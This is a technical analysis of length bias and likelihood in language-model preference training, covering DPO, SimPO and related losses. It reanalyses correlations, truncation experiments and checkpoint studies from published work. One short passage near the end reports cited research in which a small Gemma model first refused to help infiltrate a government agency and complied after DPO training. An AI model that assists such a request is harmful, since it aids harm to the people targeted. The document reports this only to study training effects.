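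*Olmo 3* (2025) reports length bias in two kinds of new preference pairs. For the first kind, a GPT model judged the answers, following an updated version of the UltraFeedback method. The answers always included some from weak models, and the worst answer became the rejected one. The second kind used no judge. The chosen response came from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a model with 0.6 billion. The GPT judge tended to prefer longer responses, and the chosen responses in the second kind were also longer. For chat data, the developers kept only pairs whose responses differed in length by at most 100 tokens.

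In the pairs made without a judge, the lengths differ because the larger model wrote more, not because anyone preferred longer answers. Similar differences between models may affect judged data. In *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), a test set labelled by language models, short texts are more common among the rejected responses, but many of the chosen responses come from large proprietary models and most of the rejected ones from smaller models. The paper notes that length can reflect useful detail in long-form writing. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) takes the opposite view of clinical answers. The winners there were also longer, but longer answers were often preferred without being better on safety.

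Studies in which people and models judged similar material give less reason than the GPT judge's results to think that AI labels favour length more than human labels do. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of multilingual answers of up to 300 words, AI judges preferred the longer answer about 60% of the time when the difference was 40–100 words, and human judges preferred it slightly more often. Both groups favoured the longer answer less strongly when the difference exceeded 100 words. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found no discernible difference in average length between preferred and other responses, whether the labels came from people or from AI. AI judges can favour length, as they did with medical answers in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), but the choice of which models' answers to pair may matter as much as the choice of labeller.

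### Scoring responses with the starting model

The likelihood of a dataset's responses can also be measured before preference training. A single forward pass of the starting model over the prompt and response gives the log-probability of each response token. The sum or mean of these log-probabilities excludes the prompt tokens, which only provide context.

The summed log-likelihood tends to fall with length because no token can increase it. If HH responses had a mean log-likelihood of −1 nat per token regardless of length, the average chosen response would score −79.6 and the average rejected one −75.7. This 3.9-nat difference, due entirely to length, would make the chosen response about 49 times less probable.

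Variation between responses weakens this relation without removing it. Suppose the mean log-likelihood varies around −1 with a standard deviation of 0.3 and is unrelated to length. Writing $m$ for the mean and $n$ for the number of tokens, the sum is $mn$, and its correlation with length is

$$\rho(mn, n) = \frac{-\sigma_n}{\sqrt{\sigma_n^2 + 0.3^2\,(\sigma_n^2 + \bar n^2)}}$$

where $\bar n$ and $\sigma_n$ are the average and standard deviation of length. With the lengths in HH this comes to −0.92. With those in TL;DR, where lengths vary less in relation to their average, it is −0.76. A strong negative correlation between length and summed log-likelihood is therefore what one should expect from any dataset of this kind, even if the model finds long and short responses equally natural.

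The mean, by contrast, can rise with length if later tokens are easier to predict. A response can open in many ways, but its later tokens are constrained by the names, phrases and line of argument already in it. Suppose the first 20 tokens average −2 nats and all later ones −0.8. A 100-token response then has a sum of −104 and a mean of −1.04, while a 200-token response has a sum of −184 and a mean of −0.92. The length gap in HH is small, so at its average lengths the chosen response's mean would be higher by less than 0.02 nats, while its sum would be lower by 3.1.

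Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection*, measured this pattern in long solutions to mathematics problems. Four reasoning models each wrote five solutions to each of 800 problems, 16,000 in all. The researchers used a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base, to compute the log-probability of each token, then averaged these within 20 bands of token position. Tokens nearer the end had higher log-probabilities on average, and longer solutions had higher mean log-probabilities. Some of the rise with position could occur because only long solutions have tokens in the last bands.

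These solutions were thousands of tokens long and were data for supervised fine-tuning, not preference pairs. The study is therefore evidence that mean log-likelihood can increase with length, but it does not show that chosen responses have a higher mean log-likelihood than rejected ones.

Its main finding also complicates the link between length and likelihood. When the researchers selected the solutions with the highest mean log-probabilities, these averaged about 9,800 tokens and the rest about 15,400. The selection favoured solutions with longer reasoning steps, because the first token of a step is hard to predict and a long step dilutes it with many easier tokens. In one pair of examples, an eight-token step had a mean of −2.15 and a 67-token step a mean of −0.41. Within each source, mean log-probability rose with total length, but the model whose solutions had longer steps scored higher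 at every total length, and such differences between sources outweighed the rise.

Wang, Miao and colleagues call the effect of total length negligible compared with that of step length, partly because total length had a coefficient close to zero in a regression. That regression is a weak test because it also includes the average log-probability of the steps' first tokens, the average for all other tokens, and the proportion of first tokens. These three quantities determine the overall mean log-probability exactly. If longer solutions have higher means because their later tokens are more predictable, the average for the other tokens already contains that effect, which leaves almost nothing for total length to explain.

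### Truncated responses

If the later part of a response is more predictable, it may also be less useful for telling a good response from a bad one. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, tested this by keeping only the first part of both responses in each pair. They trained reward models on three datasets and evaluated them on RewardBench, a benchmark of pairs in which the better answer is known.

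| Part of each response kept | Skywork | UltraFeedback | RLHFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 75.9% | 73.9% | 66.0% |
| First 50% | 75.9% | 73.3% | 72.2% |
| First 40% | 76.4% | 71.9% | 69.7% |
| First 33% | 70.0% | 70.2% | 62.4% |
| First 25% | 69.9% | 63.6% | 55.6% |

DPO gave a similar result. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a length-controlled win rate of 21.5%, which estimates how often it would win if both models' answers were equally long. Training on full Skywork responses raised this to 24.9%, and training on only the first half of each response raised it to 25.2%. With only the first quarter, the gain disappeared.

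The totals don't show the losses on some tasks. For the Skywork reward model, halving the responses lowered accuracy on ordinary chat from 80.7% to 73.2% but raised accuracy on reasoning from 70.4% to 77.7%. Most of the usable signal seems to lie in the first half of a response, but that is an average over quite different tasks.

The experiment does not rule out length as a cue, because Qi and colleagues cut each response in proportion to its own length. Keeping the first 40% reduces a chosen response of 300 tokens to 120 and a rejected one of 200 to 80. The ratio between them is unchanged, so a reward model could still learn to favour the longer response. Cutting both responses to the same number of tokens would remove that cue.

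However, proportional cuts limit how much length could explain. On UltraFeedback's own test pairs, average accuracy fell from 88% with full responses to 70.5% with only the first tenth of each, even though the cuts did not change which response in a pair was longer. Unless length is much harder for a reward model to detect in short texts, most of that fall must come from lost content.

In the same study, Qi and colleagues compared a DPO-trained model with its reference model at each position in generated answers, and found that the two differed most over the first tokens and progressively less afterwards. In the earlier worked example, training moved every token's log-probability by the same 0.01 nat, so the example probably overstates how much extra tokens at the end of a response add to its implicit reward under DPO.

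## Correlations among the responses of one model

One can test whether preference training changes the relation between length and mean log-likelihood by scoring the same responses with a model before and after training. Meng and colleagues did this for three training objectives in their work on SimPO (Simple Preference Optimisation). Their results are the main evidence that preference training can make likelihood correlate with length.

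### The SimPO objective

SimPO uses the mean log-likelihood itself as the reward. With $m_w$ and $m_l$ again standing for the mean log-likelihoods of the chosen and rejected responses, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta m_w - \beta m_l - \gamma\big)\big]$$

The loss uses no reference model. The constant $\gamma > 0$ is a target margin, the amount by which the chosen response's score should exceed the rejected one's. In one of the paper's settings, $\beta$ is 2 and $\gamma$ is 1.6, so the chosen response meets the target when its mean log-probability per token is 0.8 nats above the rejected one's. Its tokens are then about 2.2 times as probable on (geometric) average. The target applies only to the gap between the two responses, and when Meng and colleagues raised $\gamma$ from 0 to 2.4, the likelihood of chosen responses tended to fall.

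The first of their two reasons for using the mean log-likelihood is that DPO's implicit reward can disagree with it, and the mean is closer to what guides generation. A DPO-trained model gave the chosen response the higher implicit reward in 44,200 of about 60,500 training pairs, but in 21,200 of those 44,200, the rejected response had the higher mean log-likelihood.

The second reason is that a loss based on summed log-probabilities has to inflate the probabilities of long chosen responses, which Meng and colleagues warn could lead to degenerate text. In the earlier example of a 200-token and a 100-token response, with every token at −1 nat, the longer one's tokens would have to rise to an average of −0.5 nats for the two sums to match.

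With $\beta = 0.1$ and no target margin, the gradient weight for this pair is almost 1 if the longer response is chosen, but only about 0.00005 if the shorter one is. A model trained with a summed loss and no reference model therefore learns, at first, almost entirely from pairs in which the chosen response is longer, even if the dataset contains equal numbers of both kinds. DPO's reference model prevents this imbalance at the start of training. Meng and colleagues express this by rewriting DPO as a summed loss whose target margin varies from pair to pair. When the long response in the example is chosen, the target is −10, which exactly offsets its lower log-likelihood after scaling by $\beta$.

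### Correlations before and after training

Meng and colleagues computed the correlation between mean log-likelihood and length on held-out UltraFeedback responses, using a supervised fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B and models trained from it with SimPO, with DPO, and with SimPO without length normalisation. They used Spearman's $\rho$, the correlation between the ranks of the two quantities. It equals 1 if longer responses always have higher mean log-likelihoods, and 0 if the two rankings have no linear relation.

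| Model | Spearman's ρ | Longer of two responses has the higher mean (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised starting model | 0.33 | 61% |
| SimPO | 0.34 | 62% |
| DPO | 0.59 | 71% |
| SimPO without length normalisation | 0.82 | 81% |

The last column gives the chance that, of two responses drawn at random, the longer one has the higher mean log-likelihood. This chance is calculated from $\rho$, assuming that the rankings by length and by mean log-likelihood are related as they would be in a bivariate normal distribution.

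SimPO left the correlation almost exactly where it was in the starting model, at 0.34. Meng and colleagues note that DPO's value is lower than that of the unnormalised loss, and attribute this to an implicit form of length normalisation from the reference model. That is a fair comparison between the two losses, but DPO still raised the correlation by 0.26 from the starting model's value, a little over half as much as the unnormalised loss did.

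A positive correlation between length and average log-probability is to be expected even before preference training, because later tokens tend to be easier to predict. *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) reports that average log-probability rose by about 0.15 for every 10 tokens after the twentieth. That rate cannot continue for long, because log-probabilities cannot exceed zero.

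These coefficients use only ranks, so a $\rho$ of 0.82 could reflect a difference of several nats per token between short and long responses or a tiny one. They also pool responses to different prompts, so they could be positive even if length made no difference among answers to the same prompt. This could happen if some prompts called for long, conventional essays and others for short, unpredictable answers. However, pooling cannot easily explain the changes between models, because the prompts and responses were the same for each.

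### Removing length normalisation

Comparing responses within pairs avoids the pooling problem, since both answer the same prompt. Meng and colleagues plotted the gap in length-normalised reward between chosen and rejected responses against the difference in their lengths, using the UltraFeedback training pairs. After SimPO training, the gap was positive at every length difference and larger than in the starting model. In the model trained without length normalisation, the gap was negative wherever the chosen response was shorter, meaning that the longer, rejected response had the higher reward. This is expected given the near-zero gradient weight for such pairs.

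The paper describes SimPO's gap as positive for all pairs, but this can only be true on average. The paper also reports that the SimPO model still gave the rejected response the higher reward in 13,800 training pairs, or 23%.

Dropping the division by length also made the models worse. The table shows results on two benchmarks in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 general questions, uses GPT-4 Turbo itself as the baseline and reports length in characters. Arena-Hard has 500 harder technical questions, uses an older GPT-4 model as the baseline and reports length in tokens.

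| Starting model and objective | AlpacaEval 2 length-controlled win rate | AlpacaEval 2 length | Arena-Hard win rate | Arena-Hard length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base, SimPO | 21.5% | 1,868 | 16.6% | 699 |
| Mistral-Base, no normalisation | 11.9% | 2,345 | 9.4% | 851 |
| Mistral-Instruct, SimPO | 32.1% | 2,193 | 21.0% | 539 |
| Mistral-Instruct, no normalisation | 19.1% | 2,067 | 16.3% | 679 |

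Mistral-Base is the supervised model from the correlation study, and Mistral-Instruct is the developer's instruction-tuned release. Setting the target margin to zero while keeping the normalisation had a smaller effect, lowering the length-controlled win rates to 16.8% and 30.9%.

Outputs grew by 22–26% in three of the four comparisons and shrank by 6% in the fourth, which was in the Mistral-Instruct setting. Meng and colleagues describe the chosen and rejected responses in that setting as comparable in length, but call the length bias in the Mistral-Base pairs strong. Outputs on Arena-Hard still grew by 26% in the Mistral-Instruct setting, so a length gap in the data does not fully explain the growth. The imbalance in gradient weights could explain the rest.

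This is an intervention on the loss, so it is better evidence of cause than the correlations are, but it does not isolate length preference. Removing the division multiplies the reward by the number of tokens, so for a 300-token response a $\beta$ of 2 on the sum has the same effect as a $\beta$ of 600 on the mean. Unless $\beta$ is scaled down to match, the unnormalised run also trains far more aggressively. The outputs that Meng and colleagues examined were long and repetitive, which fits a model that has broken down as well as one that has learned to elaborate. Repetition by itself raises the mean log-likelihood, because a phrase is easy to predict once it has appeared several times.

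Results for other objectives in the same paper give mixed support. CPO (contrastive preference optimisation) also rewards summed log-likelihood without a reference model, and adds a term that helps maintain the likelihood of the chosen response. Its outputs were longer than SimPO's in seven of eight comparisons, by up to 51%. SLiC-HF also uses summed log-likelihood and has a similar extra term, but its outputs were longer than SimPO's in only three of eight comparisons, perhaps because its hinge loss is flat beyond the margin.

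### Correlation and output length

Meng and colleagues take the correlation of 0.82 as a sign that the unnormalised model exploits length and writes longer text. However, they note in a footnote that DPO's outputs are about as long as SimPO's or slightly shorter, even though DPO has a stronger correlation. The lengths they report show that this caveat is, if anything, too mild.

| Setting | AlpacaEval 2: start / DPO / SimPO | Arena-Hard: start / DPO / SimPO |
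|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 914 / 1,477 / 1,868 | 521 / 628 / 699 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 1,676 / 1,808 / 2,193 | 486 / 518 / 539 |
| Llama-3-Base | 1,082 / 1,585 / 1,795 | 437 / 563 / 704 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 1,920 / 1,883 / 1,825 | 596 / 528 / 504 |

In the Mistral-Base setting, where the correlations come from, SimPO's answers on AlpacaEval 2 were 26% longer than DPO's. The comparison with the starting model is more damaging to the inference. SimPO's answers were twice as long as the starting model's, but the two models' correlations are practically the same, 0.34 and 0.33, so whatever lengthened the answers had almost no effect on the correlation.

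The four models fall in roughly the same order by $\rho$ as by output length (rank correlation 0.8), with the starting model lowest and the unnormalised one highest on both. But a random ordering of four models would agree at least this well one time in six, so this is very weak evidence that the within-model correlation predicts verbosity.

A model can assign a high mean log-likelihood to long responses and still write short ones, because ordinary sampling does not compare complete responses by their mean log-likelihood. The end token determines where a response stops, but it barely affects the mean over a long response. If the log-probability of stopping after a 300-token response falls from −0.1 to −3, the chance of stopping there drops from 90% to 5%, while the response's mean log-likelihood falls by only 0.01. A model can therefore start writing much longer responses with hardly any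 change in the mean log-likelihood it assigns to held-out responses.

Whether DPO or SimPO produces longer outputs also varies. SimPO's outputs were slightly shorter than DPO's in the Llama-3-Instruct setting, and *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) found them shorter in both of its settings. On Arena-Hard, its SimPO answers averaged 796 tokens and its DPO answers 921 when training began from a supervised model. When training began from an instruction-tuned model, the averages were 505 for SimPO and 533 for DPO.

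Meng and colleagues also argue that SimPO exploits length very little, on the grounds that its length-controlled win rate is consistently higher than its raw win rate. This holds in three of their four settings, but in the Mistral-Instruct setting the raw rate is higher, at 34.8% against 32.1%. DPO's length-controlled rate is higher than its raw rate in all four settings, so this test does not favour SimPO over DPO.

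### Later measurements on other models

Later studies have measured similar correlations on text that models wrote themselves. In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) regressed several measures of uncertainty on output length for base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and EuroLLM 9B, which had no preference training. They used 2,000 examples from each of several translation, summarisation and mathematics datasets. Uncertainty based on the probability of the whole output rose with length. Perplexity, which is the exponential of minus the mean log-likelihood, generally fell, so longer outputs generally had higher mean log-likelihoods. This correlation has the same sign as the 0.33 that Meng and colleagues found before preference training.

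The remaining trend was much smaller than the one that averaging removed. For Llama on Czech–English translation, the standardised slope was 0.467 for whole-output uncertainty and −0.070 for perplexity. On the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, Llama's longer solutions had higher per-token likelihood (lower perplexity) but were less often correct.

Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, compared base and instruction-tuned versions of three models. They sampled 100 responses to each of 100 prompts per task and computed the correlation separately for each prompt before averaging, which removes the pooling problem. Instead of log-likelihood, they used the entropy rate, the average uncertainty of next-token predictions over a response. Entropy is the expected negative log-probability of the next token, so sampled responses with a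 high entropy rate generally have a low mean log-likelihood. A negative correlation in the table below therefore corresponds to the positive one in SimPO's starting model.

| Task | Qwen3-8B: base → tuned | Llama-3.1-8B: base → tuned | Gemma-3-12B: base → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | −0.02 → 0.09 | −0.27 → 0.38 | −0.13 → 0.23 |
| Coding | −0.41 → 0.61 | −0.38 → 0.26 | −0.27 → 0.40 |
| Sentence completion | 0.06 → 0.52 | −0.26 → −0.29 | −0.23 → 0.15 |
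| Story writing | −0.27 → 0.16 | −0.24 → −0.13 | −0.17 → −0.02 |

The base models mostly match the earlier findings that longer responses are more predictable per token. Tuning raised the correlation between length and per-token unpredictability in 11 of 12 cases, and in nine of the 12 the tuned model's longer responses were less predictable than its shorter ones. DPO moved the relation in the opposite direction in the Mistral experiment.

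The two results do not contradict each other outright. Cheng and colleagues measured each model on its own samples, so the text changed along with the model, whereas the SimPO study held the responses fixed. Cheng and colleagues' comparison also includes every change between the base model and its tuned release, not only preference training. Some of the correlations concern very small differences. For example, the tuned Gemma model's average entropy on coding was only about 0.04 nats per token, down from about 1.2 in the base model.

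Even so, the study is a second case in which the correlation does not rise and fall with verbosity. The tuned models generally wrote longer responses than the base models, but the correlation between length and predictability had weakened or reversed. None of these later studies scored one fixed set of responses before and after preference training, so the evidence for the rise from 0.33 to 0.59 under DPO still comes from a single starting model.

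## Correlations across training checkpoints

Testing whether models that give chosen responses a higher likelihood also write longer answers requires comparing many models or many stages of training. Shi and colleagues at the AI company Cohere did this in October 2024, and their result is the main evidence against a link.

### How the comparison worked

The experiments used two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, trained with the DPO, IPO and hinge losses at six hyperparameter values for each loss. The preference data came from a proprietary dataset and the public UltraFeedback dataset, which had 62,600 pairs for training and 647 for evaluation. Each model wrote answers to a separate set of 433 prompts, and the plots have one point for every 500 training steps.

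Each point in the length comparison pairs the mean log-likelihood of the evaluation set's chosen responses with the average number of tokens in the model's own answers. The two numbers are measured on different texts, so the likelihood of the chosen responses can fall while the average length of the model's answers stays the same.

The prompts may also have limited how long the answers could get. The example prompt that Shi and colleagues print calls for a description of a house in around 100–150 words. If many of the 433 prompts specified a similar length, answer length would vary less between checkpoints, and a correlation between length and likelihood would be harder to detect.

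### Two weak correlations

Shi and colleagues computed Pearson's $r$, the standard measure of linear correlation, once for each model size. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures.

| Model | r | p-value | Variance in length explained | Checkpoints implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | −0.114 | 0.266 | 1.3% | about 97 |
| 35B | 0.198 | 0.173 | 3.9% | about 49 |

They describe this as "insufficient evidence to reject the null hypothesis" that the two quantities have no linear relationship. That is a weaker claim than "likelihood and length are uncorrelated". A p-value of 0.266 means that, if there were no relationship, a correlation at least this far from zero would turn up about a quarter of the time. A modest real correlation could easily produce the same result, and how large a correlation is consistent with the data depends on the number of checkpoints and how independent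 they are.

Combining runs creates a separate problem that more checkpoints would not solve. Suppose two training runs produce the results below, where each cell shows the mean log-likelihood of chosen responses, then the average output length in tokens.

| Checkpoint | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Early | −0.9, 290 | −1.3, 250 |
| Middle | −1.1, 320 | −1.5, 280 |
| Late | −1.3, 350 | −1.7, 310 |

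Within each run, answers get 30 tokens longer each time the likelihood drops by 0.2, a perfect negative correlation ($r = -1$). Across all six points, $r$ is exactly zero because run A has both higher likelihoods and longer answers.

According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024), earlier work by Park and colleagues showed that DPO models write longer and longer responses as training goes on. The likelihood of chosen responses usually falls during training. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives an extreme example, in which GPT-2 Medium was trained on only 100 pairs from the HH dataset. Between the first and the thousandth pass through the data, the average summed log-likelihood fell from −247.2 to −308.3 for chosen responses and from −258.9 to −436.9 for rejected ones. If responses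 get longer and the likelihood of chosen responses falls in the same run, length and likelihood will be negatively correlated across its checkpoints, whether or not one affects the other.

Pooling can also create a correlation. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models of three sizes (1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters) on the TL;DR summaries, using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss. For IPO, they found a weak positive relation between a checkpoint's win rate and how often its implicit reward ranked the chosen response first. This came entirely from the larger models scoring higher on both measures, and there was no discernible relation among models of the same size. Shi and colleagues analysed their two model sizes separately, which avoids this problem, but each of their coefficients still appears to pool three losses and a range of hyperparameters.

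The losses are not easy to compare, either. The hinge loss acted directly on the plotted quantity, mean log-likelihood, whereas the DPO and IPO losses acted on summed log-likelihoods and changed the mean only indirectly.

The runs also deteriorated in different ways. In the DPO and IPO runs, the entropy over the ten most likely next tokens first rose and then fell, often at about the point where answer quality began to drop. In the hinge runs, this entropy kept rising while the ten tokens' combined probability fell, and the text became more random, with a risk of slipping into another language. A model that concentrates probability on a few tokens and one that picks tokens almost at random could have the same mean log-likelihood on the chosen responses, but there is no reason to expect their answers to be equally long.

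### Likelihood and answer quality

The length correlation is a small part of the study, whose main subject is "likelihood over-optimisation". Shi and colleagues compared each checkpoint's likelihoods with its win probability, an estimate of how often its answers would be preferred to those of other models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet. Win probability tended to peak at middling likelihoods, although the training objective suggests that the best checkpoints would have the highest likelihood for chosen responses and the lowest for rejected ones. The DPO and IPO runs in particular got worse after about 1,000 steps.

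They attribute this to diversity. Models that gave the chosen responses a lower likelihood used more varied word sequences across their answers, and this variety seems to have helped up to a point and then hurt.

Rafailov and colleagues had found a similar rise and fall a few months earlier. They plotted their models' win rates on summarisation, as judged by GPT-4, against the implicit reward of held-out chosen responses, using the final model and four intermediate checkpoints from each run. Win rates improved as the implicit reward fell, then declined as it fell further. They concluded that falling likelihoods need not be a problem and are even necessary for improvement.

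If the chosen responses resemble the reference model's own answers, their average log-ratio has to fall as the trained model moves away from the reference. A model cannot improve without moving, so the fall is necessary for improvement, but only in this rather trivial sense. On this reading, the likelihood of chosen responses mostly measures how far a checkpoint has moved from the reference. Output length depends on the direction of the movement, so two checkpoints that have moved equally far can write answers of very different lengths. This is perhaps the best reason to expect a weak correlation between likelihood and length across a mixed set of runs, even if the training objective strongly affects length in each of them.

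The hump in win probability at middling likelihoods also makes Pearson's $r$ a poor test. If answer length peaked there too, $r$ could be close to zero despite a strong relation between length and likelihood. A plot of the two for each run would show this more clearly than a single coefficient.

An average over the evaluation set can also hide differences between responses. In *DPO-Shift*, the chosen responses that had been most likely before DPO became much less likely on test data, while the share of responses at some other likelihood levels grew. The mean fell, but two checkpoints with the same mean could differ in which responses had lost probability, and long and short responses may not have lost it equally.

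Chosen likelihood may still be linked to length, even though the correlations did not show it. Shi and colleagues also tested the models on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, two sets of short factual questions, and checkpoints with higher chosen likelihood scored better. In their two sample questions, the high-likelihood answer is a single word or number ("Senegal" and "20"), while the middling-likelihood answer is a correct explanation of about 25 words.

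The score in this test, $F_1$, depends heavily on answer length. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the answer's words that are in the reference answer) and recall (the share of the reference's words that are in the answer). Each long answer has 22 words once articles are removed, and one of them matches the reference. Precision is 1/22, recall is 1, and $F_1$ is 2/23, or 8.7%, compared with 100% for the one-word answers. Higher $F_1$ at higher likelihood could therefore be partly due to shorter answers.

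Shi and colleagues knew that style might matter, so they had GPT-4o judge whether answers were correct regardless of wording. Scores rose overall and the trend with likelihood remained, so length does not explain all of that trend. Two selected examples are also weak evidence about length. But they point to a negative relation on questions where a one-word answer is enough, which a correlation over general chat prompts might miss.

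### Adding a likelihood loss

Shi and colleagues also tried to control the likelihood of chosen responses directly. They added a negative log-likelihood loss, the usual loss in supervised fine-tuning, which penalises the model for giving a chosen response a low probability. For DPO, they combined three values of $\beta$ with four weights for this loss, and they ran similar experiments with IPO.

The extra loss barely affected win probability in settings where it barely changed the likelihood of chosen responses. Where it raised the likelihood, the model could end up worse, consistent with the hump-shaped relationship between likelihood and win probability. In the experiments on the 35B model, runs with similar likelihoods had similar win probabilities and diversity throughout training, even when the extra loss was weighted differently.

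This experiment comes closer than the correlations to testing whether raising the likelihood of chosen responses matters, because the pairs and the preference loss stay the same while the weight on the extra loss varies. However, Shi and colleagues discuss its effects on win probability, diversity and entropy, not on output length. Comparing lengths across the four weights would have tested the proposed link directly, though not quite cleanly. The extra loss teaches a model to imitate the chosen responses, including where they end, so it could shift output length towards theirs for a reason unrelated to preference.

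Another way to keep the likelihood up is to remove the pairs that lower it most. Razin and colleagues did this with their similarity score, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites their finding that such filtering can work better than adding a supervised loss. However, filtering would be harder to interpret as a test of the effect on length. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response was often longer than the chosen one, so removing these pairs probably leaves data in which chosen responses are longer relative to rejected ones. Outputs might then lengthen because of this change in the data, regardless of what happened to the likelihood.

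The same two papers describe a case in which likelihood displacement may well have lengthened answers. Gemma-2B-it, a small Google model, at first refused a request for help infiltrating a government agency. After DPO it complied, because training had moved probability away from refusals, which are usually shorter than instructions. In other cases the probability could move to shorter text, and an average over many prompts would combine the increases and decreases in length.

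### Work since 2024

Shi and colleagues presented their study as a poster at ICML's *2nd Workshop on Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment (MoFA)* in July 2025, not in the conference's main programme. Nobody appears to have repeated the study's length correlation on other models. Later work tends to measure related quantities. Wang and colleagues, for instance, studied the response-level question of how log-probability relates to length among responses scored by one fixed model.

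*ComPO* (2025), which proposes a different way of learning from preference pairs, lists verbosity and likelihood displacement as separate failings of existing methods. It cites earlier work that traces verbosity to a bias towards longer responses in the data, and displacement to pairs whose two responses are too similar. Separate causes would explain why the likelihood of chosen responses predicts output length poorly across runs. The two could still be correlated within a run, since one dataset can contain both long chosen responses and near-identical pairs.

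The closest thing to a second checkpoint-level measurement comes from Rafailov and colleagues, and it concerns the models' own answers instead of the chosen responses. For each model size and checkpoint, they sampled answers to held-out prompts and regressed the log-ratio in the implicit reward on answer length:

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \hat\gamma\,|y| + \epsilon$$

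where $\hat\gamma$ is the fitted change per token and $\epsilon$ is the error. They then compared how much of the variation length explained ($R^2$). Length explained more in the 1B model than in the larger ones, and more in models that had stayed close to the reference. They suggest that a model with limited capacity, or little freedom to move, relies more on simple features such as length.

The log-ratio of a model's own answers tends to grow with length even if the model has learned nothing about length, which explains some of this fit. This tendency cannot easily explain the differences between model sizes, but it means that a high $R^2$ alone is not a sign of length exploitation.

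If length matters most while a model is still close to its reference, the relation between likelihood and output length may be clearer early in training than late. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) make a theoretical argument consistent with this in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*. They expand the loss around the starting point, where its second-order term is proportional to the average of $\Delta^2$, the squared gap between the two log-ratios. If the responses came from the model being trained, the gradient of this term would match that of the KL penalty in RLHF. But the pairs in a fixed dataset come from an earlier model, and the match breaks down as the trained model moves away from that earlier one.

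Nguyen and colleagues also argue that part of the gradient then pushes down the likelihood of both responses. But the term as a whole depends only on the gap, so it allows both likelihoods to fall but does not by itself cause this. Late checkpoints can therefore drift in ways that the data barely constrain, and *Rethinking DPO* reports experiments confirming that probability moves to responses outside the dataset when both likelihoods fall. Shi and colleagues combined early and late checkpoints in one correlation, which could hide a relation that holds only in the early ones.

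## What a non-significant correlation from few checkpoints shows

Shi and colleagues found correlations of −0.114 and 0.198 between the likelihood of chosen responses and the length of a model's answers, but the correlations are hard to interpret because they do not report how many checkpoints each figure came from. With 20 independent checkpoints, a correlation of 0.198 would be compatible with true values from about −0.27 to 0.59. With 2,000, the range would be 0.16 to 0.24, a weak but clearly nonzero relationship.

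### Recovering the number of checkpoints

The standard significance test for Pearson's $r$ converts it into a $t$ statistic:

$$t = r\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}}$$

where $n$ is the number of points. If the points are independent and the two quantities have no linear relationship, $t$ follows a known distribution, which gives the p-value. The calculation also works backwards. The p-value gives $t$, and $r$ and $t$ together give $n$:

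$$n = 2 + \frac{t^2(1-r^2)}{r^2}$$

For the 7B model, a p-value of 0.266 corresponds to an absolute $t$ of about 1.12, so the number of checkpoints, $n$, is about 97. For the 35B model, a p-value of 0.173 corresponds to an absolute $t$ of 1.38, so $n$ is about 49. Given the rounding in the published figures, $n$ could be 96 to 98 for the 7B model, but only 49 for the 35B model. These counts, like the intervals, power figures and further tests below, are not in the paper and were calculated from the published $r$ and $p$ for the two models.

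The training schedule gives a rough check on the number of points. One pass through 62,600 pairs in batches of 32 takes about 1,956 steps, so plotting a point every 500 steps gives three per run, or four if the starting model counts. Three losses with six settings each make 18 runs, or 54 points at three per run. A total of 49 fits this well, since some runs may have stopped early. A total of 97 is too many for 18 runs, but Shi and colleagues mention two peak learning rates and may have trained the 7B model at both. In either case, each run contributed only a few points.

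### Which correlations the data exclude

A confidence interval shows which true correlations are compatible with the data. The usual method starts with Fisher's transformation, which Shieh (2021), in *Improved procedures and computer programs for equivalence assessment of correlation coefficients*, recommends because it brings the distribution of $r$ closer to normal:

$$z_r = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

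For the 7B model, $z_r$ is −0.115, with a standard error of 0.103. The interval 1.96 standard errors either side runs from −0.317 to 0.088, which converts back to correlations from −0.31 to 0.09. The table also includes statistical power, the chance that a study of this size would find a significant result if the true correlation had a given value.

| Calculated from the published r and p | 7B | 35B |
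|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints | 97 | 49 |
| 95% confidence interval for the correlation | −0.31 to 0.09 | −0.09 to 0.45 |
| Smallest observed correlation that would be significant | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| True correlation detectable with 80% power | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Power if the true correlation is 0.2 | 50% | 28% |

If the checkpoints were independent, these data would exclude a correlation of 0.5 or more in either direction. For the 7B model, they would also exclude a positive correlation above 0.09, which would be evidence that checkpoints with higher chosen likelihood don't write longer answers. But they would not exclude a moderate negative correlation in that model or a fairly strong positive one in the 35B model. With a correlation of 0.45, likelihood would account for 20% of the variance in length. If average answer length had a standard deviation of 40 tokens across checkpoints, a checkpoint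 one standard deviation above average in likelihood would be expected to write answers 18 tokens longer than average.

Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains that a p-value above 0.05 formally supports only the conclusion that the data would be unsurprising if the true effect were zero. The study may have lacked the power to detect an effect. According to Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, around half of scientific papers mistakenly report non-significant results as showing no effect. Shi and colleagues avoid this mistake by wording their result cautiously.

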